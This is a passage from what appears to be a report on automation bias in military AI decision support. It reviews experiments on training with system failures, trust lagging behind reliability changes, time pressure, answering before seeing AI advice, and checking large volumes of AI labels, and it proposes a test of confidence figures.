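Showing people reasons to doubt an AI's answer may help them more than any of these formats. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 experiment in which an AI assistant highlighted cases that experts were likely to disagree about and gave arguments for the conflicting answers. Experts reviewed more of these cases than with an ordinary assistant. How accurately they corrected the AI's labels depended on how relevant its arguments were.

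### Training, time pressure and volume

Training should include examples of the system failing. The Patriot crews had too little practice with false alarms, and most participants in Li and colleagues' study didn't notice that the figures were inaccurate until they received feedback. But that feedback also made them reject good advice, so training also has to teach people when to rely on the system.

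Users also need retraining when a system changes. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* (Marusich, Files and colleagues), a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, reviews evidence that people's trust lags behind changes in a system's reliability and that failures affect trust more than successes do. An officer who has used a classifier over desert for a month will probably trust it too much on the first day of snow. The same could happen each time the Pentagon replaces a language model.

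Time pressure seems to make people rely more on advice, though the evidence is limited. In the nine-country experiment, participants were 3.5 points more likely to change their answer to match the AI in the harder rounds. In those rounds they had less time (7 seconds instead of 10) and also saw less of the aircraft, so either change could be the cause.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. Marusich and colleagues report that this has worked in several studies, and that in a visual search task people missed fewer targets when the computer's marks appeared only after they had looked for themselves. Answering first takes time, which a targeting cell may not have. Participants in the aircraft, city and card tasks above all answered before they saw any advice, but Maven draws its yellow box straight away, so automation bias could be worse there than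 these results suggest.

These experiments may differ most from real use in the number of outputs people have to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a system is right 99% of the time, an officer checking 1,000 of its labels has about ten errors to find, and it is hard to look closely at a label after a hundred correct ones in a row.

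Confidence figures that discriminate well between correct and incorrect labels ought to help most when analysts have time to check only a few, because analysts can use them to choose which. But the participants in these experiments handled one case after another and never had to choose which to check. A better test would give analysts 200 labels and time to check 50, show confidence figures to half of the analysts, and count the errors each group leaves uncorrected.
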